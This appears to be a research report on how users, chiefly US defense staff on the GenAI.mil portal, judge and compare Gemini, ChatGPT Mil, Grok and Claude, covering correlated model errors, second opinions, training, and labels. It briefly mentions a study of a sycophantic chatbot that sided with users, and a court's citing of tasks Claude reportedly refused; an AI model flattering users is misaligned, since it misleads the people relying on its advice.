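*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports on 388 survey responses collected in late 2025, mostly from technology forums. Of the 170 active users with complete data, 82% used two or more chatbots and 53% used three or more. Their average satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not differ significantly, but their reasons for choosing each did. People chose ChatGPT for its interface, Claude for the quality of its answers, DeepSeek because others recommended it, and Grok for its content policy.

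The order in which people used the chatbots also seemed to matter. Those who started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who switched to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this to habit, although people who have already left one chatbot may also be harder to please. If habit is the reason, Gemini has an advantage on GenAI.mil because it was offered there first, and ChatGPT has one among staff who already used it at home.

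A smaller study shows how such preferences form. For *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten people in their twenties keep a diary of their chatbot use for four days and then interviewed them. All ten had a main chatbot and turned to others to check facts, polish text or do special tasks. Several had settled on a tool for a task after a good first impression. One still trusted Claude for writing because ChatGPT had once seemed to her "showing off with fancy words." Another relied on what experts wrote on LinkedIn, and a third switched whenever a new model scored higher on a coding test.

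These people judged each tool separately, and by task. One used Gemini for long documents and Claude for complicated logic. But nobody checked whether their judgments were right, and two of their habits would make wrong judgments last. Three participants sometimes blamed their own instructions for a poor answer, so it did not lower their opinion of the tool. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar chatbot because explaining their situation to a new one took too much effort. An officer with months of saved work in Gemini would have the same reason not to try another tool, even if it were better.

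Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, compared people's choices with the tools' actual performance. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, picked two AI teammates before each round. The 16 AI systems were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had nicknames that hid the vendor. The players knew nothing about the systems at first.

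The order in which teams picked the AIs roughly matched how well the AIs played, more clearly in the in-person tournament than online. Teams also learned quickly which AI to believe when the two disagreed, choosing the right answer 27% of the time early on and 75% of the time later. This is the best evidence here that people can develop tool-specific trust in language models. However, the players learned the correct answer soon after each question and could not be swayed by a vendor's name, and an officer who uses a chatbot for a travel claim has neither advantage.

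Even with such good feedback, the teams were slow to mute an AI that kept answering wrongly. Judged with hindsight, 73% of muting decisions came too late. Another 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a game of twenty. Trusting an AI too much was therefore the more common mistake, but the teams were further off when they trusted it too little. This fits the theory that users who drop a tool stop learning about it.

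### What a hallucination does to trust

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. About two thirds of those who used such tools had noticed hallucinations, or made-up information. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a large loss.

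The 49% may not be complacent, since some had been skeptical from the start and 11% of participants said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. Some of the large losses of trust probably happened during the survey, when people who had never heard of hallucinations saw an example. One wrote that they now felt insecure about "every answer AI has ever given me."

That respondent was blaming AI in general for one chatbot's mistake, as the participants who read about faulty algorithms did. But Ryser and colleagues asked only about ChatGPT, so we can't tell from their survey how often people who lose trust in one chatbot also lose trust in others. Among the users that Awan and colleagues surveyed, hallucinations were one of the two most common frustrations with every chatbot, and most of these people kept using several. Enthusiasts, at least, evidently use chatbots often despite being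 regularly disappointed by them.

### Second opinions and shared errors

Officials and analysts have presented the choice of tools as a safeguard against such mistakes. The Air Force's personnel center also published the article in which Lopez described the three chatbots as a source of second and third opinions. Technology analyst Roger Entner told ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, that the Pentagon could form a "Council of Models" in which models from different vendors make joint decisions, and that this would be better than relying on one. Geopolitical analyst Irina Tsukerman suggested to the same site that analysts compare the models' answers and have a person look more closely when they disagree.

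Users in *LLMartini* (2025), a study of a tool for comparing chatbots, rated the need for several models at 5.53 out of 7 on average. They described browsing and comparing the answers and combining the best parts. Participants in the diary study also pasted one chatbot's answer into another to check it.

Agreement between two chatbots is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

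More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In the set of 71 models, sharing a vendor raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about two points, while a typical step up in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. An officer who gets a second opinion from a different company's model therefore gains less independence than she might expect. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly notes that adding another strong model from the same family to a group may contribute little or even reinforce the same mistakes.

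Later work confirms the pattern for newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A correlation of zero would mean that one model's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and a correlation of one would mean that they always fail together. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

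equivalent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is about 1.4.

These figures allow a rough test of the council idea. If three judges were each right 92% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, but the actual vote was right 93.3% of the time. On a second set of questions, about safety, the average judge was right 71% of the time. Independent mistakes would have raised the vote to about 80%, but it reached only 68%. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more varied, but on the first set the larger panel did slightly worse than the three strong models alone.

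Answering questions about Colombian law is closer to the officer's work than judging answers is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The comparison is a little unfair to the vote, because a user without test results would not know which model is best. The researchers conclude that better models or grounding in the legal texts will improve reliability, but consensus will not.

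Some of the shared errors may not be errors, since human graders also make mistakes and disagree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists disagreement among human raters, shared training, and ambiguous instructions as possible reasons why two quite different kinds of AI judge made the same mistakes. The data could not separate these explanations.

### An example with two tools

Suppose two tools are each wrong on 20 of every 100 questions about travel rules, and each question has two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the errors are correlated, the chance is

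0.2 × 0.2 + correlation × 0.2 × 0.8

With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, this is about 13%, more than three times as high. The correlation for travel rules could well be different, so the example shows only how much the correlation matters.

The officer asks both tools every question. She accepts an answer when they agree and checks the regulation when they don't. Checking still takes five minutes, and a missed mistake still wastes thirty.

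| Errors | Both right | One wrong | Both wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 6% | 280 minutes |
| Correlation 0.56 | 73 | 14 | 13 | 15% | about 460 minutes |
| Fully shared | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20% | 600 minutes |

With only one of these tools, she should check every answer, because its 20% error rate is above the break-even rate of one in six. Checking them all takes 500 minutes. If the two tools' errors are independent, comparing their answers exposes 16 of each tool's 20 mistakes and saves her 220 minutes. With the correlation of 0.56, it exposes only seven of the 20 and saves about 40 minutes. That saving would disappear if asking the second tool and comparing the answers took just half a minute per question.

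Most real questions have more than two possible answers, so two chatbots that are both wrong may contradict each other and alert the user to a mistake. If the chatbots gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, as in the larger set of questions that Kim and colleagues used, about 10% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If they did so 87% of the time, as in the test of Colombian law, about 13% would be wrong.

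The more alike the tools are, the more reasonable it is for her to expect, based on Gemini's record, that ChatGPT Mil will be as accurate. But similar tools will probably also get the same questions wrong, which makes ChatGPT Mil a poorer check on Gemini.

### Better decisions or only more confidence

People do not use second opinions as consistently as the officer in the example. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had participants decide whether movie reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. In one experiment, with 516 people, some also saw a second opinion that supposedly came from another AI. (The opinions really came from human workers, and only the label changed.)

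The second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a typical participant without a second opinion followed a correct AI about 85% of the time and a wrong one about 75%. These figures fell to about 70% and 51% when the first AI was contradicted by a second one that often disagreed with it. Participants avoided some mistakes but also rejected some good advice, and their accuracy did not improve. When the second AI usually agreed with the first, participants were less accurate than those without second opinions.

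Asking for second opinions only when needed may work better. In another experiment, with 336 people, only some participants could request a second opinion, which supposedly came from another person. Those who asked for one accepted less wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, but only if the second source usually agreed with the AI. This finding is tentative because people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't.

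In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found some benefit from consulting more AI advisers. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again, with advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time. Three advisers raised accuracy on income from 70.6% to 73.7% and on dating from about 64% to 68%, with no clear gain on reoffending. Five were no better than three. The advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o. The researchers picked models whose predictions differed from case to case, whereas commercial chatbots may be more alike.

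Unanimous panels influenced participants more than split ones. On the income task, participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three AIs agreed on it and 46% of the time when the panel was split. Those whose first answer was right kept it 21% of the time when all three AIs agreed on a wrong answer and 60% of the time when the panel was split. Confidence rose after the advice in most groups, whether people had heard from one AI or five.

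The trivia players also relied on agreement. When they revised an answer, they cited agreement between AIs 55% of the time and a particular AI's reputation only 2% of the time, although they had learned which AIs were good. This served them well on average, as their final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their first guesses and 59% for an AI picked at random. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. An officer with the wrong hotel rate in mind could make the same mistake if Grok agrees with her and Gemini gives the right rate.

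People may find agreement reassuring even when it has no value as evidence. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave used-car buyers advice from an AI whose separate parts either agreed or disagreed. The study set the AI's accuracy at 75% in both cases, yet participants still took agreement as a good sign. They never learned the results, so they had no chance to discover that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right.

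Repetition by a single chatbot can have a similar effect. In a small study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with ChatGPT's help and later returned to them. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in eight, but they changed their answer in only three. One reason they gave for greater confidence was that ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. An officer who asks Gemini the same question twice mostly learns how consistent Gemini is, since a model that has misunderstood a regulation may well do so again.

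## What defense organizations report about use, guidance and training

Most of the public evidence on how defense staff use chatbots at work comes from officials, who count users and issue rules, and from reporters, who quote some of the people who have to follow those rules. Nearly all of it concerns Gemini, which was the only chatbot on GenAI.mil until 31 August 2026. But many staff had previously used other chatbots, such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT or the public ChatGPT, so the material contains some evidence about what people carry over from one tool to the next.

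### How many people use the portal

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the best-known figures in June 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December and that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were now "using AI every day," according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described the 1.5 million as "daily users."

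Other counts put that reading in doubt. In February, an official gave a figure of 1.1 million "unique users," according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. CDO Magazine (2026) repeated a figure of 1.3 million users from a department post in May. Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million in early July, in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, and Military Times reported that the department counted more than 1.7 million unique users by the end of August. Michael's 1.5 million falls between the May and July counts, so he was probably quoting the same running total, which would normally include anyone who had logged in even once. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), a think-tank commentary, changes the meaning of the 1.7 million figure by calling the same people "active users."

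The number of prompts makes 1.5 million daily users even less likely. By late May, 1.3 million users had sent a little over 57 million prompts in five and a half months, which is about 44 per user and roughly 350,000 a day. Even if nobody sent more than one prompt a day, the portal could have had only about 350,000 users on an average day, and daily use would have had to quadruple within weeks to match Michael's statement. In late September, the Pentagon's top AI officer reported more than two million users in one week, which is a better measure of regular use because it covers a fixed period.

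An average of 44 prompts also gives a user little experience with a tool. Over five kinds of task, that is about nine prompts each, and the user learns how reliable the tool is only from the answers she checks. In the worked example, it took 18 checked answers to one kind of question to correct a wrong opinion of Tool B. Most users in May had probably sent fewer than 44 prompts, since a few heavy users raise the average. Many people who opened ChatGPT Mil in September may therefore have had a firm opinion of Gemini based on little evidence.

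The 80,000 figure is the weakest. Fortune (2026) described it as the number of personnel using commercial AI tools in December 2025, but SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* reports that about 700,000 people used NIPRGPT. Both numbers could be right if Michael left out government-built tools. In that case, the growth from 80,000 to 1.5 million is partly a change in what officials counted, and several hundred thousand people had formed habits on another chatbot before they first used Gemini.

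### What users thought of the first tool

DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, published nine days after GenAI.mil launched, draws on conversations with current and former personnel, from junior troops to senior officials. Most asked for anonymity because they did not have permission to talk to the press. Many were unsure, for different reasons, how much to trust the platform.

Some people doubted the tool before they had tried it. When a pop-up urged staff to use AI, people in one senior Army official's office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit decided not to use the portal until someone told him which workflows it was for. He had been skeptical of AI before the launch, so his refusal reflects his view of AI, and of how the department introduced it, more than the quality of Gemini.

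Others already trusted chatbots they had used elsewhere. An infantry corporal who had used only commercial chatbots drafted standard operating procedures for his company with Gemini's help, and his superiors praised the result. He also warned that everyone should proofread and check what it writes. Michael similarly attributed the portal's growth to staff who used AI in their private lives and "knew what it could do." If he is right, trust in public chatbots helped make Gemini popular within the department. But Defense Secretary Hegseth had also ordered everyone to log in and use the portal, which alone could explain much of the growth.

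Users who knew the older military tools disagreed about whether Gemini was better. One senior Army official called it one of the better models the Army had received, if not the best, and said its answers read more like natural language. A defense official said people were "furious" that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT. The first judgment was based at least partly on style and the second on features, and neither official mentioned how often the tools had been wrong. Both distinguished between the tools, but preferring Gemini's prose is no reason to check its answers less.

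The most specific complaint was about search. In the older military tools, users or their units chose the documents the chatbot consulted. A defense official told DefenseScoop that Gemini's default use of stored web content was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context." A setting turned this off, but the official said the average user would not know to look for it and nobody had offered training. A Google representative did not answer the detailed questions but pointed to a document on how the company selects its sources.

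"Catastrophic" is probably too strong, since published tests found that search made Gemini models more accurate on hard factual questions. For a travel regulation, though, an outdated web page can easily be worse than no page. If a former NIPRGPT user had learned to trust answers because they drew on documents her own unit had chosen, the change could also mislead her into trusting Gemini's answers for a reason that no longer applied. The complaint may be out of date for policy questions, because CDAO has since moved the department's policy search service to the portal.

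A military reservist who used Gemini to write 60-day training plans found them acceptable, though they lacked the proper doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop." He said the chatbot "feels like a friend," but cautioned that its answers were not always true or private. Some of the harshest criticism came from Tyler Saltsman, whose company EdgeRunner AI builds models for the military. He made the fair point that operators can't know what went into a commercial model's training, though his company sells an alternative.

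### What staff hear about choosing a tool

The best-known advice on which tool to use, Gemini for search and ChatGPT for text, began as one official's personal preference in an interview with Nextgov. Military Times then reported the official as saying that Gemini "is useful for search," which sounds more like an assessment than a preference.

Published tests of the commercial versions support the advice only modestly, showing a small lead for Gemini on search and none for ChatGPT's model on documents. The official's quoted remarks do not cover Grok. An officer who followed the advice would lose little, provided she checked each tool just as carefully on the task it was supposed to suit.

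The department has mostly described the chatbots' features. In the releases that Lopez quotes, ChatGPT Mil supports "document-heavy unclassified work," while Grok for Government offers different reasoning modes, workspaces and reusable playbooks. A user could read the description of ChatGPT Mil as a recommendation to use it for summarizing regulations, although Gemini had been doing such work on the portal for months. The department also had reasons for adding vendors that were unrelated to which chatbot suits which task. An official told Vincent the aim was an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock," meaning dependence on a single supplier.

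The data rules apply to the portal as a whole. On 28 January 2026, senior Navy leaders, including the department's chief information officer, signed a memorandum that made GenAI.mil the mandatory platform for generative AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*. Gemini was the only tool on the platform at the time, but because the memorandum names the platform, it appears to cover the chatbots added later too. The Marine Corps' *ENTERPRISE GENERATIVE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AVAILABILITY AND GOVERNANCE* allows Marines, civilians and contractors to enter controlled unclassified information from government equipment, but bars personal, health and classified information.

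A single set of data rules does not help staff decide which answers to check, and neither does Michael's comparison of AI with a web browser. At the Hudson Institute he said that the rules for AI were "not that different" from those for browsing, where policy also forbids certain searches. The comparison holds for what staff may look up. But staff can judge a web page by its author, and that habit does not transfer to a chatbot, which writes its own text.

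The chatbots carry a general warning. According to an article from the Department of War's Joint Base San Antonio, the tool reminds users to double-check everything it provides. Anyone who followed this advice would never over-rely on any tool, but would waste time checking the good ones. People with deadlines will probably skip some checks, and they can't use a warning that is the same for every answer to decide which checks to skip.

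Some staff also have more than three chatbots to choose from. The Marine Corps set out to move all duplicate general-purpose AI use onto the GenAI.mil portal, but the Army kept its older tools available. The Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security, was developing its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton, and its members could reportedly also open GenAI.mil on their work devices.

### Courses on the tools

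In its release for the December launch, the Department of War offered free training to every employee, with sessions "designed to build confidence in using AI." A week later, DefenseScoop's sources said they had seen no formal training or comprehensive guide, only a ban on uploading personal data. There may have been training that they had not found. Either way, the stated aim is a problem, because more confidence helps only users who trust the tool too little.

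Demand for training then exceeded supply. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up and that there was still a waiting list. That is about 3% of the 1.5 million users he cited, although he may not have counted people who took online courses on their own. A Navy memorandum from early spring listed other free options, such as a lecture series at the Naval Postgraduate School, LinkedIn Learning, Google Skills and Microsoft Copilot, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and technology.

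The closest thing to tool-specific training came with the August launch. Lopez wrote that live and on-demand courses were available for each platform. Such a course can teach a chatbot's modes, settings and how to attach files, and it could have told Gemini users how to turn off the stored web content. It is unclear whether any course compares the chatbots' error rates or tells staff what to unlearn when they switch chatbots. Course designers would have had little to draw on without published accuracy figures for the portal's versions. Vendors such as Google also have little reason to teach where a competitor does better.

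Some instruction happens in person. In July, an Air Force captain from the CDAO taught Pacific Fleet sailors to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force works inside units, MeriTalk reported. Its leader, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, said his team built an agent with officers of the 101st Airborne Division and then relied on trained "champions" to spread it. A champion who has used all three chatbots for a unit's own work could be the best available guide to their differences. But a champion who was disappointed by one chatbot early on could tell everyone who asks, and few of them would then try it themselves.

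The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department unit in charge of responsible AI use had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026, according to UA.News' *GAO*, a summary of Defense News reporting. By April, 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. The council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap partly to the need to write guidance on generative AI.

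Six of the ten defense organizations that the GAO surveyed said that sharing resources and practices would help them apply the department's AI principles. The findings concern oversight in general and don't show that staff misjudge chatbots, but they may explain why advice on choosing among the tools has come from press interviews. The office had few people to test the chatbots or write comparisons, and its representatives did not expect to fill the vacancies during its reorganization.

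### The removal of Claude

Some defense staff had to stop using Anthropic's Claude because of a dispute over what the company would let the military do with it, not because of its accuracy. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes the company's account from a court petition. According to that account, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, and in September 2025 it demanded the model for "all lawful uses." Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

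The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not decide which lawful purposes the military can use its tools for. In March 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Michael defended the decision on CNBC in November, in remarks quoted in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker. He said that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that a company with such terms was a risk to a department whose suppliers build weapons. The two sides therefore also disagree about what the restrictions covered.

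Two courts reached different results on the two designations. In late August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first as invalid under its statute and as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed government version. The majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The majority also cited tasks that the model had supposedly refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those issues.

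On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor." The government has asked the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude, and the California ruling stands.

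A department spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Michael said more narrowly on CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war or supply-chain activities, or for the things Anthropic refused to do, which leaves open whether it used Claude for anything else.

None of the reports on Claude's removal measures what users carried over to the replacements. This is a missed opportunity because the switch was forced. People usually leave a chatbot after it has disappointed them, so most who switch have a low opinion of it. Claude's users had to leave whatever they thought of it, so a researcher could have compared how closely satisfied and dissatisfied users checked their next tool. That tool may not have been one of the three on GenAI.mil, because Claude never joined that portal and many of its users probably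 worked on other systems. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon had signed agreements for classified work with seven companies, including Google and OpenAI.

How much users should have changed their checking after the switch depends on the task. On search questions in the published tests, Claude and Gemini gave wrong answers about equally often, so a user who checked Gemini's answers as carefully as she had checked Claude's would have been about right. Claude declined to answer more often, so Gemini might seem reckless to her even though its answers were about as reliable. On documents, every leading model was wrong too often for her to skip checking. The government's versions may behave differently from the commercial ones.

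A planner who judges what policy allows by what Claude refuses could not do the same with a tool whose vendor had accepted looser terms, and might take that tool's answers as permission.

The designation could also have affected trust in the opposite direction. "Supply chain risk" describes the relationship between a vendor and the department, and the reported rulings do not depend on how often Claude's answers were right. Staff who heard the phrase could still take it as a verdict on quality, just as they could take IL5 accreditation as a promise of accuracy. They might then doubt work they had already done with Claude, or doubt other chatbots that seem similar. The majority's point about updates, however, also applies to other vendors. Google, OpenAI and xAI train their models and can change them too, so an officer who finds that point convincing has the same reason to worry about every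 tool on the portal.

### What counts and interviews leave out

Officials often describe the chatbots' benefits as time saved. Michael said a report to Congress that used to take 200 staff hours could take five. In congressional testimony, the department said nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had produced an exercise operations order in six weeks, work that traditionally took a much larger staff six to nine months. Hetrick's agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The officials promoting the tools supplied these figures without error counts, though the savings may be real. The Next Web noted in June that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or internal assessment of the portal's output quality.

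If a survey counts time saved but not later rework, excessive trust can look like efficiency. An officer who accepts all of Tool B's answers spends no time on checks that day, but the rework comes later, and some of it falls on other offices. In the survey, she would look more productive than a colleague who checked every answer, although the colleague lost less time overall. The title of the Navy's training memorandum includes "Measuring Time Savings," so such comparisons could affect what commanders encourage.

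Interviews with reporters are also limited because people who volunteer tend to have strong views. The interviews about Gemini took place in its first nine days on the portal, before most users could have learned how often it was wrong. Interviews also can't separate what a user thinks of Gemini from how trusting she is in general. All of these reports come from the United States, so they can't show how staff would handle the different choice they would face in a force with one approved chatbot or its own model.

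Two days after the portal opened, ClearanceJobs (2025) quoted an outside expert, Purtilo, who said that failing to examine the effects in detail would be a missed opportunity. He also advised the department to add other chatbots so that staff would weigh competing ideas. The department has since added two, but there is no published study of how people use them together.

The portal keeps chat histories, so the department could probably see who moves from Gemini to ChatGPT Mil and for which tasks. Those records would show use more precisely than any interview, but little about reliance. The chat history would look the same whether an officer checked a hotel rate against the regulation or pasted it straight into her claim.

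## Experiments on training and labels that keep trust specific

The Defense Department could help staff judge each chatbot on its own record by showing information such as the tool's error rate on the screen, or by teaching staff to track that record themselves. Researchers have tested versions of both approaches, but nearly always with one AI system at a time. The closest parallel to several tools behind one login is an experiment in a simulated house.

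### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms through a phone app, either by hand or by leaving it to the automation. Half had one voice assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant in each room, each with its own name and voice. Every room worked perfectly for 12 rounds. Over the next 48 rounds, the automation in the living room failed 40% of the time. Students rated their trust in each room from 0 to 100 before and after the failures.

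| Room | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell reliably only in the living room. With one voice, trust in the three good rooms rose by about 20 points, although those rooms worked exactly as before. An officer who sees one chatbot fail badly might therefore come to trust the others too much. In the gauge experiments, by contrast, one bad aid lowered trust in the good ones.

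Lopez and colleagues took the rise as a sign of system-wide trust, but they also mention that the students with one voice may have ended up with the more accurate opinions. The three good rooms never failed, so a rating of 65 was closer to the truth than one of 43. A label can therefore keep trust specific without making it accurate.

The number of voices had no statistically detectable effect on how often students used the automation. Use of the good rooms rose from about 35% to 51% of rounds in the one-voice group and hardly changed in the four-voice group. That difference could be chance, but with 41 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. The assistants announced every failure, whereas a chatbot does not announce that its answer is wrong.

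This gap between ratings and behavior matters to label designers, because a label that changes only what people say about a tool will not keep mistakes out of their paperwork. The same gap appeared in a much larger experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to side with them. Some of them saw one of three warning labels. A plain notice that they were talking to an AI made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels lowered trust slightly. A random person who saw one of these would report more trust than a random person who saw no label about 45% to 47% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The labels had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

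### Who the chatbot seems to be

A chatbot's persona had a much larger effect on decisions. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural India screenshots of chatbot answers about matters such as vaccination dates. Four personas gave the same advice: one was neutral, one reported what most health workers nearby did, one told a story about a colleague, and one spoke for the state health department. Half of the answers were wrong, and the workers said whether they would follow each one. The table gives the percentage of answers they would have followed.

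| Speaker | Routine questions: wrong answers | Routine questions: right answers | Hard questions: wrong answers | Hard questions: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 55.6 | 81.8 | 53.3 | 85.7 |
| Most colleagues | 57.1 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 71.4 |
| A colleague's story | 90.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Health department | 9.1 | 90.5 | 7.1 | 88.9 |

These percentages come from small groups. Workers followed 34 of 36 wrong answers that came in a colleague's story, and 2 of 25 that came in the health department's voice. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, though its exact size is uncertain. The workers liked the colleague's story best and the department's voice least, so asking staff which tool they prefer would be a bad way to find the safest one.

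The workers' explanations limit how far this result applies to defense tools. Several said the official tone reminded them of their training, so they compared the answer with what they had learned. One said, "I slowed down and compared." An officer who never learned the hotel rate could not make that comparison. At the German university, where the official chatbot carried the logo, people trusted it more than ChatGPT and noticed fewer mistakes. An official tone may therefore lead people who know the rules to check answers more carefully and people who don't to check them less carefully.

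The result for the colleague's story gives the department a clearer reason to avoid presenting a chatbot as a fellow soldier, or as the "teammate" in Hegseth's message, even though Wadhwa and colleagues used still images and their participants had never used a chatbot built on a language model. Regular users may be less easily swayed.

There is less evidence on the effect of a model's name. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) shows that describing an AI's supposed values can lower people's reliance on it, which helps only if they reject the bad suggestions and keep the good ones. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested language models as judges of text, and Gemini preferred text falsely labeled as Claude's 51% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude's unlabeled text. Labels may affect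 people less, but anyone scoring two tools' answers can easily hide the names.

### Notices and confidence figures

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of making people more careful in a study of 400 participants: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and an answer that left the conclusion to the user. People accepted bad advice less often, but they generally did not get better at judging when to rely on the AI. A notice that makes officers reject good and bad answers alike would lead them to trust too little instead of too much.

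*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues from earlier research on warnings that users come to treat a repeated notice as background text. It adds that users may read "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the tool more. The three chatbots on GenAI.mil would probably all carry similar notices, which would not help staff tell the tools apart.

A confidence figure beside each answer is more specific, but tests of such figures are not encouraging. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time:

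| What participants saw | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 48.5% |
| The answer and its predicted probability | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

The probabilities did not help. The language model's explanations helped a great deal, but even with them participants corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. In earlier tests reviewed in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), however, explanations raised trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, whereas links to sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. For questions about regulations, a link to the relevant paragraph is therefore better than an explanation, and it also makes checking quicker.

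Even an accurate confidence figure may not overcome what a user already thinks of the tool. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors diagnose 30 written cases with a simulated AI. The doctors always saw the AI's confidence, which matched how often it was right. After each case they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When doctors had first reached a different diagnosis, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% otherwise. When trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. An officer who brings high trust from Gemini to a new tool could likewise ignore a low confidence figure.

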